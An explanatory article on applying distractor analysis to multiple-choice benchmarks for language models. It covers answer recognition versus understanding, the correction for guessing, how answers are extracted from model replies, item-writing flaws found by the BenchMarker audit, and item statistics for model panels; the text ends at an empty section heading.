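# Using distractor analysis to tell understanding from answer recognition in model evaluations

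## What a multiple-choice score records

Distractor analysis examines which wrong answers examinees choose on a multiple-choice test, how often they choose them, and whether weak examinees choose them more than strong ones do. Test makers have long used it to find faulty questions and to learn what a test measures. Language models are now tested on many of the same kinds of exam, and developers usually report the percentage correct. Two models with the same percentage may have reached their answers in different ways, which the score doesn't show.

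Multiple-choice questions are still common in language-model benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 of these benchmarks and found multiple-choice questions in 40.0% of them.

A multiple-choice question together with its options makes up an item. The question part is the stem, the option scored as correct is the key, and the wrong options are distractors, there to attract people who lack the knowledge that the item tests. Molfese, Moroni and colleagues (2025), in *Right Answer, Wrong Score*, use a short item about deserts as an illustration, and it has all the parts:

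| Part | Text |
|---|---|
| Stem | A desert environment is |
| Distractor | A. dry and grass covered |
| Distractor | B. lush and tropical |
| Key | C. arid and parched |
| Distractor | D. dry, damp, and lush |

### Five routes to the key

The obvious way to get this item right is to know what a desert is like and what "arid" means. That knowledge counts as understanding, at least of the modest kind the item requires.

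An examinee with shakier knowledge can work by elimination, ruling out B because deserts are not tropical and D because it contradicts itself, then guessing between A and C. People disagree about how much credit this deserves. Ruling out options takes knowledge of the subject, and doctors narrow down a diagnosis in much the same way. But a doctor has to come up with the candidates first, whereas the exam supplies them, and someone who can only reject bad answers may be unable to answer without a list. Molfese and colleagues cite work from 2025 suggesting that language models sometimes choose this way, picking the least incorrect option.

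A model can even do well without seeing the stem. Three of the four options mention dryness, which suggests that the missing question concerns a dry place, and "arid and parched" describes one most fully. Molfese and colleagues also cite a 2024 study by Balepur, Ravichander and Rudinger in which models scored highly with the question removed. Working back from the options to the question is also a disputed case, because it can take considerable reasoning and subject knowledge, though not the reasoning the item was written to test.

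An examinee can also use surface cues, which are regularities in the form of the options that have nothing to do with deserts. If test writers tend to make the key longer than the distractors, an examinee who always picks the longest option will beat chance, though that habit fails here because the key is the shortest of the four. An examinee may also remember the item. For a language model, this means contamination, where the training data contains test items or close copies. Neither using a surface cue nor recalling a memorised letter amounts to understanding. Bean and colleagues give "repeating memorised answers is not reasoning" as an example of a boundary that a benchmark's definition could set.

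Answer recognition here usually means picking the key from cues in the options or from memory of the item, without the knowledge or reasoning the item is meant to test. Elimination is a borderline case. A single correct answer looks the same whichever of the five routes produced it, so evaluators who want to separate the routes have to change the item, for instance by withholding the stem (which gives choices-only accuracy) or the options (which gives option-free accuracy).

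### The correction for guessing

Pure luck is the one contribution that has a simple formula. Suppose an examinee knows the answers to a share K of the items and guesses on the remaining 1 − K. If every item has k options and the guesses are blind, one guess in k hits the key. Accuracy A is then

A = K + (1 − K)/k

and solving for K gives

K = (kA − 1)/(k − 1).

A score of 70% on four-option items therefore implies K = (4 × 0.70 − 1)/3 = 60%. On a 100-item test, for example, the examinee gets 30 items wrong. A blind guesser on four options misses three times for every hit, so 30 misses imply about 10 lucky hits, which leaves 60 items the examinee knew. With ten options, lucky guesses add much less to the score, and the same 70% implies that the examinee knows about 67%.

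The correction reduces low scores the most. GPQA Diamond is a set of 198 graduate-level science questions with four options each. *GPQA Diamond Benchmark*, a results page from the model-testing firm Artificial Analysis, reports that PhD experts score 65% and skilled non-experts with web access score 34%. After the correction, the experts score 53% and the non-experts 12%.

All of this rests on blind guessing, meaning that an examinee either knows the answer or has no idea. Real examinees are mostly somewhere in between. Take three of them, each with 70 right out of 100 four-option items:

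- One knows 60 answers and guesses blindly on 40, for 10 lucky hits. The formula gives 60, correctly.
- Another knows only 40, but on each of the other 60 can rule out two distractors and guess between the two options left. That yields 30 hits. The formula still gives 60, which is 20 too many.
- The last knows 70 and holds a firm misconception about the other 30, choosing an attractive distractor every time. The formula gives 60 again, this time 10 too few.

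So the corrected figure can be too high or too low, and it is impossible to tell which from the score alone. The counts of each wrong answer give some evidence. Blind guesses should spread evenly over the three distractors, while the wrong answers of the examinee with the misconception cluster on one.

A language model's guesses are often not random. Evaluators often run models at temperature zero, which means the model always takes its most probable next word and so tends to give the same answer when a question is repeated. The 1/k then holds only as an average over many items, and only if whatever makes the model favour an option is unrelated to the position of the key. Molfese and colleagues describe earlier research which found that models favour some positions over others. A model that picks A whenever it is stuck will get a quarter of those items right if the keys are spread evenly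 across the four letters, and some other share if they aren't.

Test makers can also let examinees decline to answer instead of guessing. One of Artificial Analysis's indexes includes the multiple-choice questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a hard academic benchmark, with an added option to decline.

### How evaluators read a model's choice

A student marks a box. A model produces text, or probabilities for text, and somebody has to turn that into a letter.

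The method that takes the least compute reads the model's choice from its next-token probabilities, without having it write out an answer. The evaluator ends the prompt with "Answer:" and looks up the probability the model gives to each of the letters A, B, C and D as the next token (a word or a piece of one). The most probable letter counts as the choice. This method is called first-token probability, and *Improving LLM First-Token Predictions in Multiple-Choice Question Answering via Output Prefilling* (2025) describes two ways it fails. The model's most probable first token may not be an option letter, or it may be a letter that means something else. For example, a reply that starts "A desert is very dry" opens with the article "A", not a choice of option A.

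A variant scores the words of each option instead of its letter. *Do LLMs Make Mistakes Like Students?* (2025) gives the model the stem with one option at a time and averages the log-probability over the option's tokens, so that length doesn't sway the comparison. Because each prompt leaves out the other options, the model can't reject them one by one.

Evaluators now more often have the model write its answer, which may be a bare letter in a fixed format or reasoning followed by a letter. *GPQA Diamond* (2026), from Vals AI, another firm that tests models, uses a prompt that requests step-by-step reasoning followed by a sentence naming the answer, and a text pattern extracts the letter from that sentence. Other evaluators give the whole reply to a second language model to identify the choice.

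Molfese and colleagues measured how much the score depends on this step. They gave three benchmarks to eight models of 1 to 8 billion parameters, small by current standards, under four kinds of prompt. They read the choices with first-token probabilities, with a list of 18 text patterns, and with xFinder, a language model trained to extract answers. These are the scores, in percent, of one model, Qwen2.5-7B, on OpenBookQA, a science test:

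| Prompt | Text patterns | First-token probability | xFinder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stem and options, no required format | 77.0 | 87 | 85.2 |
| Reasoning first, then the answer | 88.8 | not applicable | 89.0 |
| Answer in a fixed format | 87.2 | 87.2 | 87.4 |
| Five example questions first | 89.4 | 90.2 | 89.4 |

In the top row, the model's score differs by ten points depending on the method of reading its answers. Under that prompt, it ranks fourth among the eight models with text patterns and first with either of the other methods. With a fixed format, the gap nearly disappears.

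Four people read 1,000 replies to questions from MMLU-Redux, a corrected subset of the broad exam benchmark MMLU, to find out which reading was right. Agreement was scored on a scale where 100 is perfect and 0 is the level expected by chance. Average agreement with the four readers was 95.3 for the better version of xFinder, 92.5 for text patterns and 86.4 for first-token probability. The readers' agreement with one another was 98.5. First-token probability had its lowest score, 74.7, when the prompt left the answer format open.

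Requiring a fixed answer format makes measurement tidier but gives models less room to reason. On the science and mathematics questions in MMLU-Redux, the average score measured by xFinder was 47.2% when models reasoned first and 43.6% when they had to answer in the fixed format.

Using a second model to extract answers also causes errors. One reply in the study argued that most Venus figurines come from Europe and then concluded "Answer: B. Africa". The human readers marked contradictions like this as no valid answer, but when Molfese and colleagues built 1,000 such replies, the better version of xFinder flagged only 1.9% of them. A more serious problem is that the extractor sometimes answers the question itself, so part of the score reflects its ability rather than the tested model's. Given OpenBookQA options and a text that gave none of them as the answer, it still named a letter in about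 half of cases under one prompt, and 77% of those letters were correct.

Accuracy can vary far more between extraction rules outside multiple choice. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) applied three extraction rules to one fixed set of answers to a school mathematics benchmark, and accuracy ranged from 54.59% to 90.37%.

These errors distort a distractor analysis more than an average score. A sentence that happens to start with "A" is counted as a choice of distractor A. A reply that the pattern can't parse is marked wrong, although the model may have chosen the key or chosen nothing. So the analyst needs the chosen option for every item, with separate codes for replies that contain no answer or several. The evaluation in *QVAC Genesis III* (2026) records replies this way and also reports the share with a clear choice. In the human-read sample of Molfese and colleagues, 58 of the 1,000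 replies had no valid answer.

### Construct validity

Even if the reading is perfect, the score is still a count of keys chosen, and the people who quote it usually want to make a broader claim about something like scientific reasoning or medical knowledge. Whether the score supports that claim depends on its construct validity, the degree to which it reflects the ability it is said to measure. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) describes a construct as a theoretical quantity that, unlike height, cannot be measured directly. The idea comes from psychological testing, and the same work traces its core to a 1955 paper by Cronbach and Meehl.

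Two of the checks are statistical. Scores on tests of the same ability should correlate with each other (convergent validity), and less closely with scores on tests of other abilities (discriminant validity). Other checks look at the content. The desert item might appear in an earth science test, but a child who has lived in a desert could easily miss it if they had never met the words "arid" and "parched", so the item partly tests vocabulary. Bean and colleagues advise benchmark makers to measure the phenomenon "and only the phenomenon", and say that the required answer format and the automatic reading of replies can contaminate a score. They found that 53.4% of the benchmark papers they reviewed presented evidence of construct validity.

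The five routes create a construct-validity problem. A physics score that models earn partly by elimination and partly from memory may still rank them sensibly, but it supports a claim about their understanding of physics only to the extent that they used physics to reach the right answers.

### Few errors left at the top

Distractor analysis needs wrong answers, and the best models of 2026 give hardly any on the well-known tests. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra has the top GPQA Diamond score in Artificial Analysis' results, 96.3%, which means about seven wrong answers on 198 questions with 594 distractors. Seven wrong answers are too few to show a pattern, and one misread reply would be a seventh of the data. Comparisons between the top models are just as unreliable, because a one-point gap is two questions and Epoch AI, a research group that runs its own GPQA evaluations, puts the standard error of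 its scores at around 2–3%.

The correction for guessing also makes little difference at a score this high, lowering 96.3% to 95.1%. Blind luck is no longer a serious explanation of the score, but elimination, surface cues and memory all remain possible, and the formula doesn't correct for any of them.

Artificial Analysis (2026) dropped GPQA Diamond from its main index in September because models had saturated it. Its *Intelligence Benchmarking* now lists nine tests in that index, none of them multiple choice. Vals AI has archived GPQA Diamond too. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) found that nearly half of 60 language-model benchmarks were saturated, and that older benchmarks were more likely to be.

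Lower-scoring models make most of the errors. Vals AI's archive covers 138 models, with scores from 95.45% down to 27.02%, which is close to blind guessing. GPT-4o mini, at 44.19%, missed about 110 of the 198 questions, and GPT-3.5 missed nearly 140. To find out which distractors attract any answers, an analyst needs a model panel, the set of models whose answers are analysed together, that includes many models like these. The panel can't show whether the last seven mistakes of a much stronger model follow the same pattern.

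## Check how the items and their wrong options are written

A panel's wrong answers are informative only if the wrong options are well written. No model picks an absurd distractor, so the item effectively has one fewer option. If a distractor is actually correct, strong models pick it and are marked wrong. An analyst can catch many of these faults by reading the items before looking at any answers.

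### Where the rules come from

Test writers have had rules for writing items and wrong options for decades. Thomas Haladyna and Steven Downing published a list in 1989, which is presented in *Multiple-Choice Item-Writing Rules*, a handout from Penn State's Schreyer Institute. *A Review of Multiple-Choice Item-Writing Guidelines for Classroom Assessment* (Haladyna, Downing and Rodriguez, 2002) checked 31 guidelines against 27 textbooks on testing and 27 studies and reviews. Much of the evidence was agreement among textbook authors, so some of the rules reflect professional custom more than experimental findings.

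The list of item-writing rules that researchers now apply to AI benchmarks comes from nursing exams. In *The frequency of item writing flaws in multiple-choice questions*, Tarrant, Knierim and colleagues (2006) took 32 guidelines from the literature, tried them on 250 questions from one nursing department, and kept the 19 that at least one question broke. Four reviewers then read 2,770 of the department's questions and found at least one flaw in 46.2% of them and more than one in about 12%. Because the 19 rules were chosen using mistakes in one department's exams, they could not include a fault that only a language model would make.

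Four of the rules matter most for distractors:

- A distractor should be plausible. According to OTC's *How to better prepare Multiple Choice exams For Instructors* (2022), a college guide, it should look right to students who haven't learned the material and wrong to those who have. The 1989 list recommends building distractors from students' common errors.
- It should be clearly wrong, so that the item has exactly one best answer. In the nursing exams, 5.6% of questions had several correct answers or none.
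- It should match the key in grammar, length and detail. Examinees can throw out an option that doesn't fit the stem, and a tired writer often gives the key more words than the rest.
- It shouldn't overlap with the key. If the key is "a mammal" and a distractor is "an animal", anyone who picks the distractor is right too.

Haladyna (2022), in *Creating multiple-choice items for testing student learning*, gives an example of an item with implausible distractors. It asks for the most important factor in growing avocados, and the options are adequate water, an ideal climate, good luck and a green thumb. Only water and climate are serious answers, so someone who rules out the other two and guesses will be right half the time instead of a quarter. Haladyna thinks three options are enough, because nobody would usually choose a fourth or fifth.

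The evidence from students on implausible distractors is mixed. *Examining the impact of specific types of item-writing flaws on student performance* reports that implausible distractors raised average scores but did not change how well questions separated strong students from weak ones. It contrasts this with an earlier study in which questions with them were less likely to separate students well.

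Some flaws raise scores and others lower them. *Multiple-Choice-Item Formats* (2003), from the US National Board of Medical Examiners, distinguishes flaws that help testwise examinees (people good at exploiting the format) from flaws that add irrelevant difficulty. *Technical flaws in multiple-choice questions in the access exam to medical specialties* reports that in Spain's exam in the early 2010s, about 20% of items had a flaw that helped testwise candidates and about 60% had one that added irrelevant difficulty. A test with many flaws of both types can still produce a believable average.

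### One item, rewritten

Balepur, Rajasekaran and colleagues (2026), in *BenchMarker*, a toolkit for finding faults in multiple-choice benchmarks, use this item as an illustration:

| Part | Text |
|---|---|
| Stem | The appropriate place to put this item is a recycling bin |
| Distractor | A. used motor oil |
| Key | B. used soda can |
| Distractor | C. used styrofoam plates |
| Distractor | D. left over medicine |

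It takes four steps to repair.

1. Turn the stem into a question. The original is a statement about an unnamed "item", and the reader has to work out the task from the options. "Which of these belongs in a household recycling bin?" is clearer. The word "household" matters, because some garages and collection points do recycle used motor oil, and without it option A is arguably correct.
2. Match the grammar. "This item" is singular and "plates" is plural, which counts against C before anyone thinks about recycling. All the options should be singular.
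3. Remove the odd one out. The soda can is the only drink on the list, so an examinee could choose it for that reason alone. Better distractors come from the same setting as the key and from mistakes people really make: a foam coffee cup, a broken drinking glass (glass bottles are recyclable, so why not this?) and a used paper napkin.
4. Check each new distractor against the facts. Some towns do collect foam cups, so for an examinee who lives in one of them the item now has two right answers. The simplest solution is to drop the cup, which leaves three options.

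| Part | Text |
|---|---|
| Stem | Which of these belongs in a household recycling bin? |
| Distractor | A. broken drinking glass |
| Key | B. empty soda can |
| Distractor | C. used paper napkin |

The rewritten item is fairer, but it requires some knowledge of how recyclers sort glass and paper, whereas anyone who can tell a drinks can from hazardous waste could solve the old one. A model's score on one item therefore can't be used as its score on the other. Replacing the distractors removed a cue but also introduced a second right answer, which was found only by checking the facts.

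### Language models as item reviewers

Reading items this closely is slow, and benchmarks can have thousands. BenchMarker hands the job to language models, with a separate prompt for each of the 19 nursing rules. A prompt contains the rule's name and definition, three items that break the rule and three that don't. The model returns a pass or a fail with a short explanation, and its instructions are to pass an item when in doubt. Different models judge different rules, depending on which agreed best with people: GPT-5 judges whether distractors are plausible, for instance, and Gemini 2.5 Flash judges whether there is a single best answer. A full run costs about 2 cents per item with Gemini 2.5 Flash alone, or 10 to 15 cents with Gemini 2.5 Pro. (The toolkit also searches the web for leaked items and tests whether models can answer from the options alone.)

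Balepur and colleagues checked the judges against human labels. One researcher made 3,419 judgments, each applying a single rule to a benchmark item. A second researcher relabelled a sample and agreed with the first at least 85% of the time on every rule. Another 4,123 labels came from an existing set of university exam questions.

The best single judge on the benchmark items, Gemini 2.5 Pro, agreed with the human label 82% of the time. That is less impressive than it sounds. Most items pass most rules, and a judge that always answered "no flaw" would have agreed 74% of the time. Cohen's kappa, written κ, corrects for agreement by chance:

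κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement)/(1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement here is about 62%, so κ = (0.82 − 0.62)/(1 − 0.62) = 0.53, a little over halfway from chance to perfect agreement. On the university exams κ was only 0.33, and the judge that always answers "no flaw" would have been more accurate than Gemini (93% versus 86%).

The same figures give a rough idea of how often a flag is right. Human labels supported about two in three of Gemini's flags on benchmark items, but only about three in ten on the university exams. The audit's flags should be right somewhat more often, since it uses the best judge for each rule.

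The rules on distractors are among the harder ones to automate. For Command R, a downloadable model that Balepur and colleagues recommend to researchers without access to commercial ones, κ was 0.94 for spotting a "none of the above" option, 0.40 for implausible distractors and 0.26 for more than one correct answer. Finding the words "none of the above" takes no subject knowledge, but deciding whether a distractor is actually correct can take as much as answering the item. *AI-Enabled Quality Assurance for Multiple-Choice Assessment Items* (Moore and Diana, 2026), a review whose first author also worked on BenchMarker, describes a similar pattern in a study of dental questions. GPT-4 found all seven duplicate questions but only three of eight flawed distractors and one of six wrong or missing answers.

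So a flag is best treated as a reason to check an item. Someone who knows the subject should read the flagged items and a random sample of the unflagged ones, because without that sample there is no way to estimate how many faults the judges missed.

### The audit of 12 benchmarks

Balepur and colleagues ran the judges on up to 1,000 items from each of 12 benchmarks and counted an item as unacceptable if it broke two or more rules. They credit this cutoff to Tarrant and colleagues, whose article doesn't set one. They also gave the items to ten models, the strongest of them from 2025, and compared the models' average accuracy on unacceptable items with that on the rest.

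| Benchmark | Origin of the items | Items breaking 2+ rules | Accuracy on these | Accuracy on the rest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAT | student exams | 25% | 0.74 | 0.79 |
| ARC | student exams | 43% | 0.86 | 0.89 |
| AQuA | student exams | 44% | 0.68 | 0.81 |
| MMLU | student exams | 64% | 0.77 | 0.83 |
| SuperGPQA | experts with language models | 77% | 0.45 | 0.57 |
| OpenBookQA | crowdworkers | 90% | 0.86 | 0.92 |
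| PIQA | crowdworkers | 93% | 0.90 | 0.93 |
| SocialIQA | crowdworkers | 95% | 0.79 | 0.97 |
| CommonsenseQA | crowdworkers | 96% | 0.77 | 0.89 |
| QASC | crowdworkers | 97% | 0.60 | 0.70 |
| TruthfulQA | the benchmark's authors | 97% | 0.77 | 0.93 |
| HellaSwag | language models | 100% | 0.78 | none left |

Every benchmark made from student exams has a lower share of unacceptable items than any benchmark made from other sources. Student-exam items also break the rules on distractors less often. The judges found implausible distractors in 11% of student-exam items versus 56% of the others, more than one best answer in 8% versus 30%, and mismatched grammar in 5% versus 44%.

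The absolute numbers are less reliable than the contrast, because any of the 19 judges could wrongly flag a sound item. If each judge did so 5% of the time, independently of the others, a flawless item would get at least one flag 62% of the time and two or more 25% of the time. The SAT's figure is also 25%, so its items may be nearly free of flaws. False alarms at that rate can't explain shares above 90%.

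### Lower accuracy and changed rankings

Across all 12 benchmarks, average accuracy was 0.75 on items that broke two or more rules and 0.83 on the rest. Bad writing may explain this gap by making models fail on things they know. There is some evidence that this happens in people. Tarrant and colleagues cite a 2005 study by Downing of US medical school exams in which 10–15% of the students who failed would have passed without the flawed questions.

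But the eight-point gap is a correlation, and part of it comes from the mix of benchmarks. Only about 17% of the items had fewer than two flags, and by a rough count more than half of those come from ARC and MMLU. GPT-5's overall accuracy rose from 87.8% to 95.8% when Balepur and colleagues discarded every item with two or more flags, but it also rose to 91.6% when they discarded the same number of items at random. Random removal alone shouldn't raise a score, so the random draws presumably kept the same number of items from each benchmark as the clean set did. If so, nearly half of GPT-5's gain came from giving more weight to benchmarks where it scores higher.

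The gap also appears within each of the 11 benchmarks where a comparison is possible, which is better evidence. But some of these comparisons use very few items. TruthfulQA's 0.93, for example, comes from about a dozen. Within a benchmark, the flagged items may also cover harder subjects, or be harder questions that needed longer and more awkward wording. Moore and Diana point out that filtering can't show whether the flaws cause the gap, and they propose paired comparisons, in which the same question appears with and without the flaw.

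Discarding the flawed items also changed the ranking of the ten models, by up to two places. Gemini 2.5 Pro went from third to first, and Claude 4.5 Sonnet from second to fourth. Removing items at random moved each of these two models by one place, and a significance test indicated that the overall change in ranking was larger than random removal would produce. The top four models had started within two percentage points of one another, so small changes in score could reorder them. Someone choosing between two close models might still choose differently after the flawed items are removed. The bottom four models kept their places, so the audit gives no reason to worry about comparisons between models that are far apart.

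### Repairs that add flaws

When a benchmark becomes too easy, one remedy is to add distractors. MMLU-Pro is a harder revision of MMLU with distractors written by language models. The ten models averaged 0.79 on MMLU and 0.63 on MMLU-Pro. BenchMarker's judges found implausible distractors in 17% of MMLU-Pro items, compared with 7% in MMLU, and a distractor that is actually correct in 22%, compared with 10%.

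An implausible distractor makes an item look harder to guess than it is. A correct distractor is worse. Balepur and colleagues give an example from MMLU-Pro, an item that asks how an element's atomic number changes after it emits certain particles. The key is "zero", but one of the added distractors is "does not change", which means the same thing. The atomic number is the number of protons in the nucleus. Emitting an alpha particle removes two protons and emitting an ordinary beta particle adds one, so a nucleus that emits one alpha and two betas, for example, keeps the same atomic number. A model that works this out has no reason in the physics to prefer either option. If it picks "does not change", the scorer marks a correct answer as an error, and in a count of wrong choices the distractor will look like a misconception that is surprisingly common among strong models. If it picks "zero",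 it may have done so only because the question seemed to call for a number.

A model that knows every answer, and chooses evenly when two options are right, would score 95% if 10% of the items had a second right answer and 89% if 22% did. That six-point difference is more than a third of the 16-point drop from MMLU to MMLU-Pro, so some of the drop probably comes from items with two correct options rather than from harder questions. The estimate depends, though, on flags for one of the rules that are hard for language models to judge.

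Other repaired benchmarks have also fixed some flaws while leaving or worsening others. GoldenSwag is a filtered version of HellaSwag, a test in which models choose the best ending for a short description. The filtering cut the share of items with more than one correct answer from 18% to 4%, as intended, but the share with mismatched grammar rose from 68% to 79%. MMLU-Redux corrects wrong answer keys and ambiguous questions in MMLU, but has about the same rate of writing flaws.

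Balepur and colleagues also tried having language models repair flawed items. They took items from TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common falsehoods, and asked GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet and a Qwen model to correct each one, given a list of the rules it broke.

| Model doing the repairs | Items breaking 2+ rules, before and after | Items with no flaw after repair | Items with a new flaw |
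|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 97% → 64% | 26% | 56% |
| Claude Sonnet | 97% → 64% | 32% | 68% |
| Qwen 235B | 97% → 68% | 26% | 62% |

The repairs helped, but most items were still unacceptable by the same standard, and more than half had a new flaw. BenchMarker's own judges marked the repaired items, so some of the new flaws may be false alarms. Nobody checked whether the repaired items still asked about the same falsehood, and revision can change an item's content. In another trial that Moore and Diana review, 20 economics questions were revised using GPT-4o and a set of rules, and experts judged 17 of the results flawless but only 14 faithful to the original content.

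After any repair, it makes sense to recheck all the rules, not only the one that prompted the change. A subject expert should also go through the options without being told the answer key and mark every one that could be defended as correct. Moore and Diana advise keeping the original next to the revision, which also lets an evaluator run the whole panel on both.

### Rules to break on purpose

The rules come from classrooms, and the reasons for some of them don't apply to model evaluations. Tarrant and colleagues discourage words like "always" and "never" because health science students learn that their subject has few absolutes, so they can rule out options containing these words. In mathematics, a statement containing "always" may be true. Moore and Diana warn that an automatic checker can mistake underscores in a programming question's code for a fill-in-the-blank gap. The rubric counts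 a long stem full of irrelevant detail as a flaw, but a test of long-document reading needs one.

NOTA is the exception that matters most for model evaluations. The 1989 list says to avoid it or use it sparingly. Tarrant and colleagues explain that it shows only that an examinee can detect wrong answers, and that when it is the key, the writer has to be certain no other option could be defended. But with a language model, the evaluator may want to measure exactly that ability to detect wrong answers. A model that tends to pick the least incorrect option will do so even when all the substantive options are wrong, and a NOTA option gives it a way to reject them. The writer still has to be certain that none of those options could be defended, so the distractors in a NOTA item need more careful checking than those in an ordinary item.

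Moore and Diana recommend recording an item's format and intended examinees before applying the rubric, and letting the reviewer answer "not applicable". Some researchers defend bad grammar in benchmarks, arguing that real users write that way too. Balepur and colleagues reply that researchers should then add the errors systematically, ideally as a separate task, so that they know which items have them.

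## Count which wrong options are chosen, and by whom

Someone reading an item may suspect that a distractor is too weak or is actually correct, and counting who chose it is one way to test this. Teachers and exam boards do this after an exam and call it item analysis. The basic version needs only each examinee's choice on every item.

### Four statistics for one item

Suppose 100 examinees answer a four-option item whose key is B. The analyst ranks them by their scores on the rest of the test, calls the top 50 strong and the bottom 50 weak, and counts the choices in each group. (The ranking leaves out the item itself, because otherwise getting it right would help put someone in the strong group.)

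| Option | Strong, of 50 | Weak, of 50 | Share of all | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 15 | 17% | −0.26 |
| B (key) | 40 | 20 | 60% | +0.40 |
| C | 7 | 8 | 15% | −0.02 |
| D | 1 | 7 | 8% | −0.12 |

Item difficulty is the share of examinees who choose the key, here 0.60. The name is confusing because a higher value means an easier item.

The last column gives each option's upper-minus-lower discrimination index, which is the number of strong examinees who chose the option minus the number of weak ones who did, divided by the size of one group. The key's index is (40 − 20)/50 = 0.40. *Relations of the Number of Functioning Distractors With the Item Difficulty Index* (Chauhan, Chauhan and colleagues, 2023) treats 0.35 or more as excellent for a key and 0.20 or less as poor. A distractor should have a negative index, meaning that more weak examinees than strong ones chose it.

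A works well by this standard, and D works on a smaller scale. C attracts strong and weak examinees alike, so someone should review it. It may be ambiguous, partly right, or worded in a way that confuses people at every level. With groups of 50, the standard error of C's index is about 0.07, so its true value could plausibly be anywhere from −0.16 to +0.12.

Many analysts compare only the extremes of the class, such as the top and bottom 27%. This usually gives a larger index than splitting the class in half, so indices from different splits aren't comparable.

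Any such grouping ignores differences within each group. The point-biserial correlation keeps them. It is the ordinary correlation between choosing an option (1 for yes, 0 for no) and the score on the rest of the test:

r = ((M₁ − M₀)/s) × √(p(1 − p))

M₁ is the mean score of the examinees who chose the option, M₀ is the mean score of everyone else, s is the standard deviation of all scores, and p is the share of examinees who chose the option. If the 17 examinees who chose A averaged 50 points and the other 83 averaged 62, with a standard deviation of 12, then r = (50 − 62)/12 × √(0.17 × 0.83) = −0.38.

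This correlation can mislead for distractors on hard items. Suppose only 10 of 100 examinees choose the key, and they average 80 points. Another 70 choose A and average 50, and 20 choose D and average 60. D gets a positive correlation because everyone else, mostly people who chose A, averages only about 54. But the people who chose D average 20 points less than those who chose the key, as they should if D is a good distractor. *Examining distractor qualities of pediatrics subject tests from a national assessment* (Pan and Jiang, 2022) therefore uses a version by Attali and Fraenkel that compares the people who chose a distractor only with those who chose the key. In the first example, this comparison makes C look a little better, because 7 of the 15 people who chose it were strong, compared with 40 of the 60 who chose the key.

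Under the 5% rule in *An assessment of functioning and non-functioning distractors in multiple-choice questions* (Tarrant, Ware and Mohammed, 2009), a distractor counts as functioning if at least 5% of examinees choose it and its discrimination is negative. All three distractors in the table meet both conditions, but C's discrimination would have been zero if one more strong examinee had chosen it.

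### How many distractors work on student exams

Tarrant and colleagues applied the rule to seven nursing tests with 514 four-option items and 1,542 distractors. Of the distractors, 35.1% were chosen by fewer than 5% of students, and 10.2% were chosen by nobody. Only 52.2% of the distractors passed both parts of the rule, and only 13.8% of items had three functioning distractors.

The results look even worse for the Swiss federal medical graduation exams, which more than 600 candidates took each year. *Rarely selected distractors in high stakes medical multiple-choice examinations* (Rogausch, Hofer and Krebs, 2010) analysed 737 five-option items from these exams and found that 68.3% of the 2,948 distractors each attracted fewer than 5% of the candidates.

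Distractors often fall below the 5% cutoff because easy items produce few wrong answers. If 90% of examinees choose the key, three distractors split the other 10% and can't all reach 5%. On the Swiss items from 2005, candidates chose the key about 78% of the time, so even an equal split would have given each of the four distractors an average of 5.5%, barely above the cutoff.

Rogausch and colleagues argue for a cutoff of 1% instead. Usually no more than 5% of candidates fail these exams, so a distractor chosen by fewer than 5% may still be one that unprepared candidates choose. They also found that candidates who chose a distractor below the 1% cutoff typically scored 7.6 points below the overall median, compared with 3.9 points for those who chose a more popular one. One percent of 600 candidates is only six people, so the result for any single rare distractor is weak evidence.

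Difficulty doesn't fully explain how many distractors function. Chauhan and colleagues gave a 200-item test to 400 medical graduates. The average difficulty was 0.58, and 84% of the distractors functioned. One of the nursing tests was slightly harder, with a mean score of 55.5%, but only 47.2% of its distractors functioned. Better-written distractors in the medical test could account for the gap, as could its larger and perhaps more varied group of examinees.

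Pan and Jiang adjust the cutoff for difficulty, using a formula they credit to Raymond and colleagues:

cutoff = 0.1 − 0.1 × (share who chose the key)

The adjusted threshold is a tenth of the wrong answers, which is 4% of all answers for an item that 60% get right and 1% for an item that 90% get right. On 19 paediatrics items taken by 44,332 examinees in China, the flat 5% rule flagged 32 of the 76 distractors and the adjusted threshold flagged 25. The number flagged fell from three to one for an item that 88% got right, but rose from one to two for an item that 36% got right.

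The adjustment can't show why an item is easy. If all three distractors are absurd, a few careless errors may spread evenly over them, and then all three pass. The adjustment also works better for items with four or five options than for items with more. On a ten-option item, an even split gives each of the nine distractors 11% of the wrong answers, which is barely above the cutoff, so the cutoff should be lower for a benchmark like MMLU-Pro.

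### From a class to a model panel

The method can be applied to models with few changes. The table has a row for each model, a column for each item and the chosen option in each cell. If the evaluator shuffled the options, each cell should record the option's text instead of its letter.

Statistics from students can't replace this count. *LLMs Struggle to Measure What Distinguishes Students of Different Proficiency Levels* (2026) compared the choices of models and people on 502 items from reading tests. How often models chose a distractor correlated only moderately with how often people did (0.315), and the correlation for the distractors' discrimination was just 0.086. A distractor that separates strong students from weak ones may therefore fail to separate strong models from weak ones.

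*AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) reports difficulty and discrimination for 567 MMLU items and 1,000 MMLU-Pro items. The MMLU results come from 66 models from before November 2023, and the MMLU-Pro results from 72 models from after June 2024. Discrimination is the correlation between getting an item right and the score on the rest of the test. It reached 0.84 for one MMLU item but was close to zero or negative for others, so models that got those items right did not tend to do better on the rest of the test. Possible reasons include ambiguity and miskeying, where the answer key marks the wrong option as correct.

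Those figures use only right and wrong answers, and counting how many models choose each option gives a better idea of the cause. Suppose that 15 of the 20 strongest models in a panel choose C and only 4 choose the keyed answer, while 5 of the 20 weakest choose C and 9 choose the keyed answer. The keyed answer's discrimination is then −0.25 and C's is +0.50. A wrong answer key would explain this well, but so would a trap that only capable models know enough to fall into. Someone who knows the subject has to read the item to find out which it is. If C and the keyed answer are both correct, as with the "does not change" option in MMLU-Pro, strong models may split between them.

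On the easiest items, the 5% rule stops working. When more than 95% of the panel chooses the key, no distractor can reach 5%, however good it is. The few errors may still be informative. Say that 96 of 100 models are right and the other four all choose the same distractor. If each error were equally likely to land on any of three distractors, the chance of this would be

3 × (1/3)⁴ = 1/27,

or about 4%. That is unusual enough to justify reading the item, which may be miskeyed or contain a trap that several models share. With 96 models on the side of the key, miskeying is the less likely explanation, unless the four dissenters are among the strongest models or the others have memorised a wrong published answer. A large benchmark will also produce some coincidences. Among 270 items with four errors each, about ten would show this pattern by luck alone.

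### Models share wrong answers

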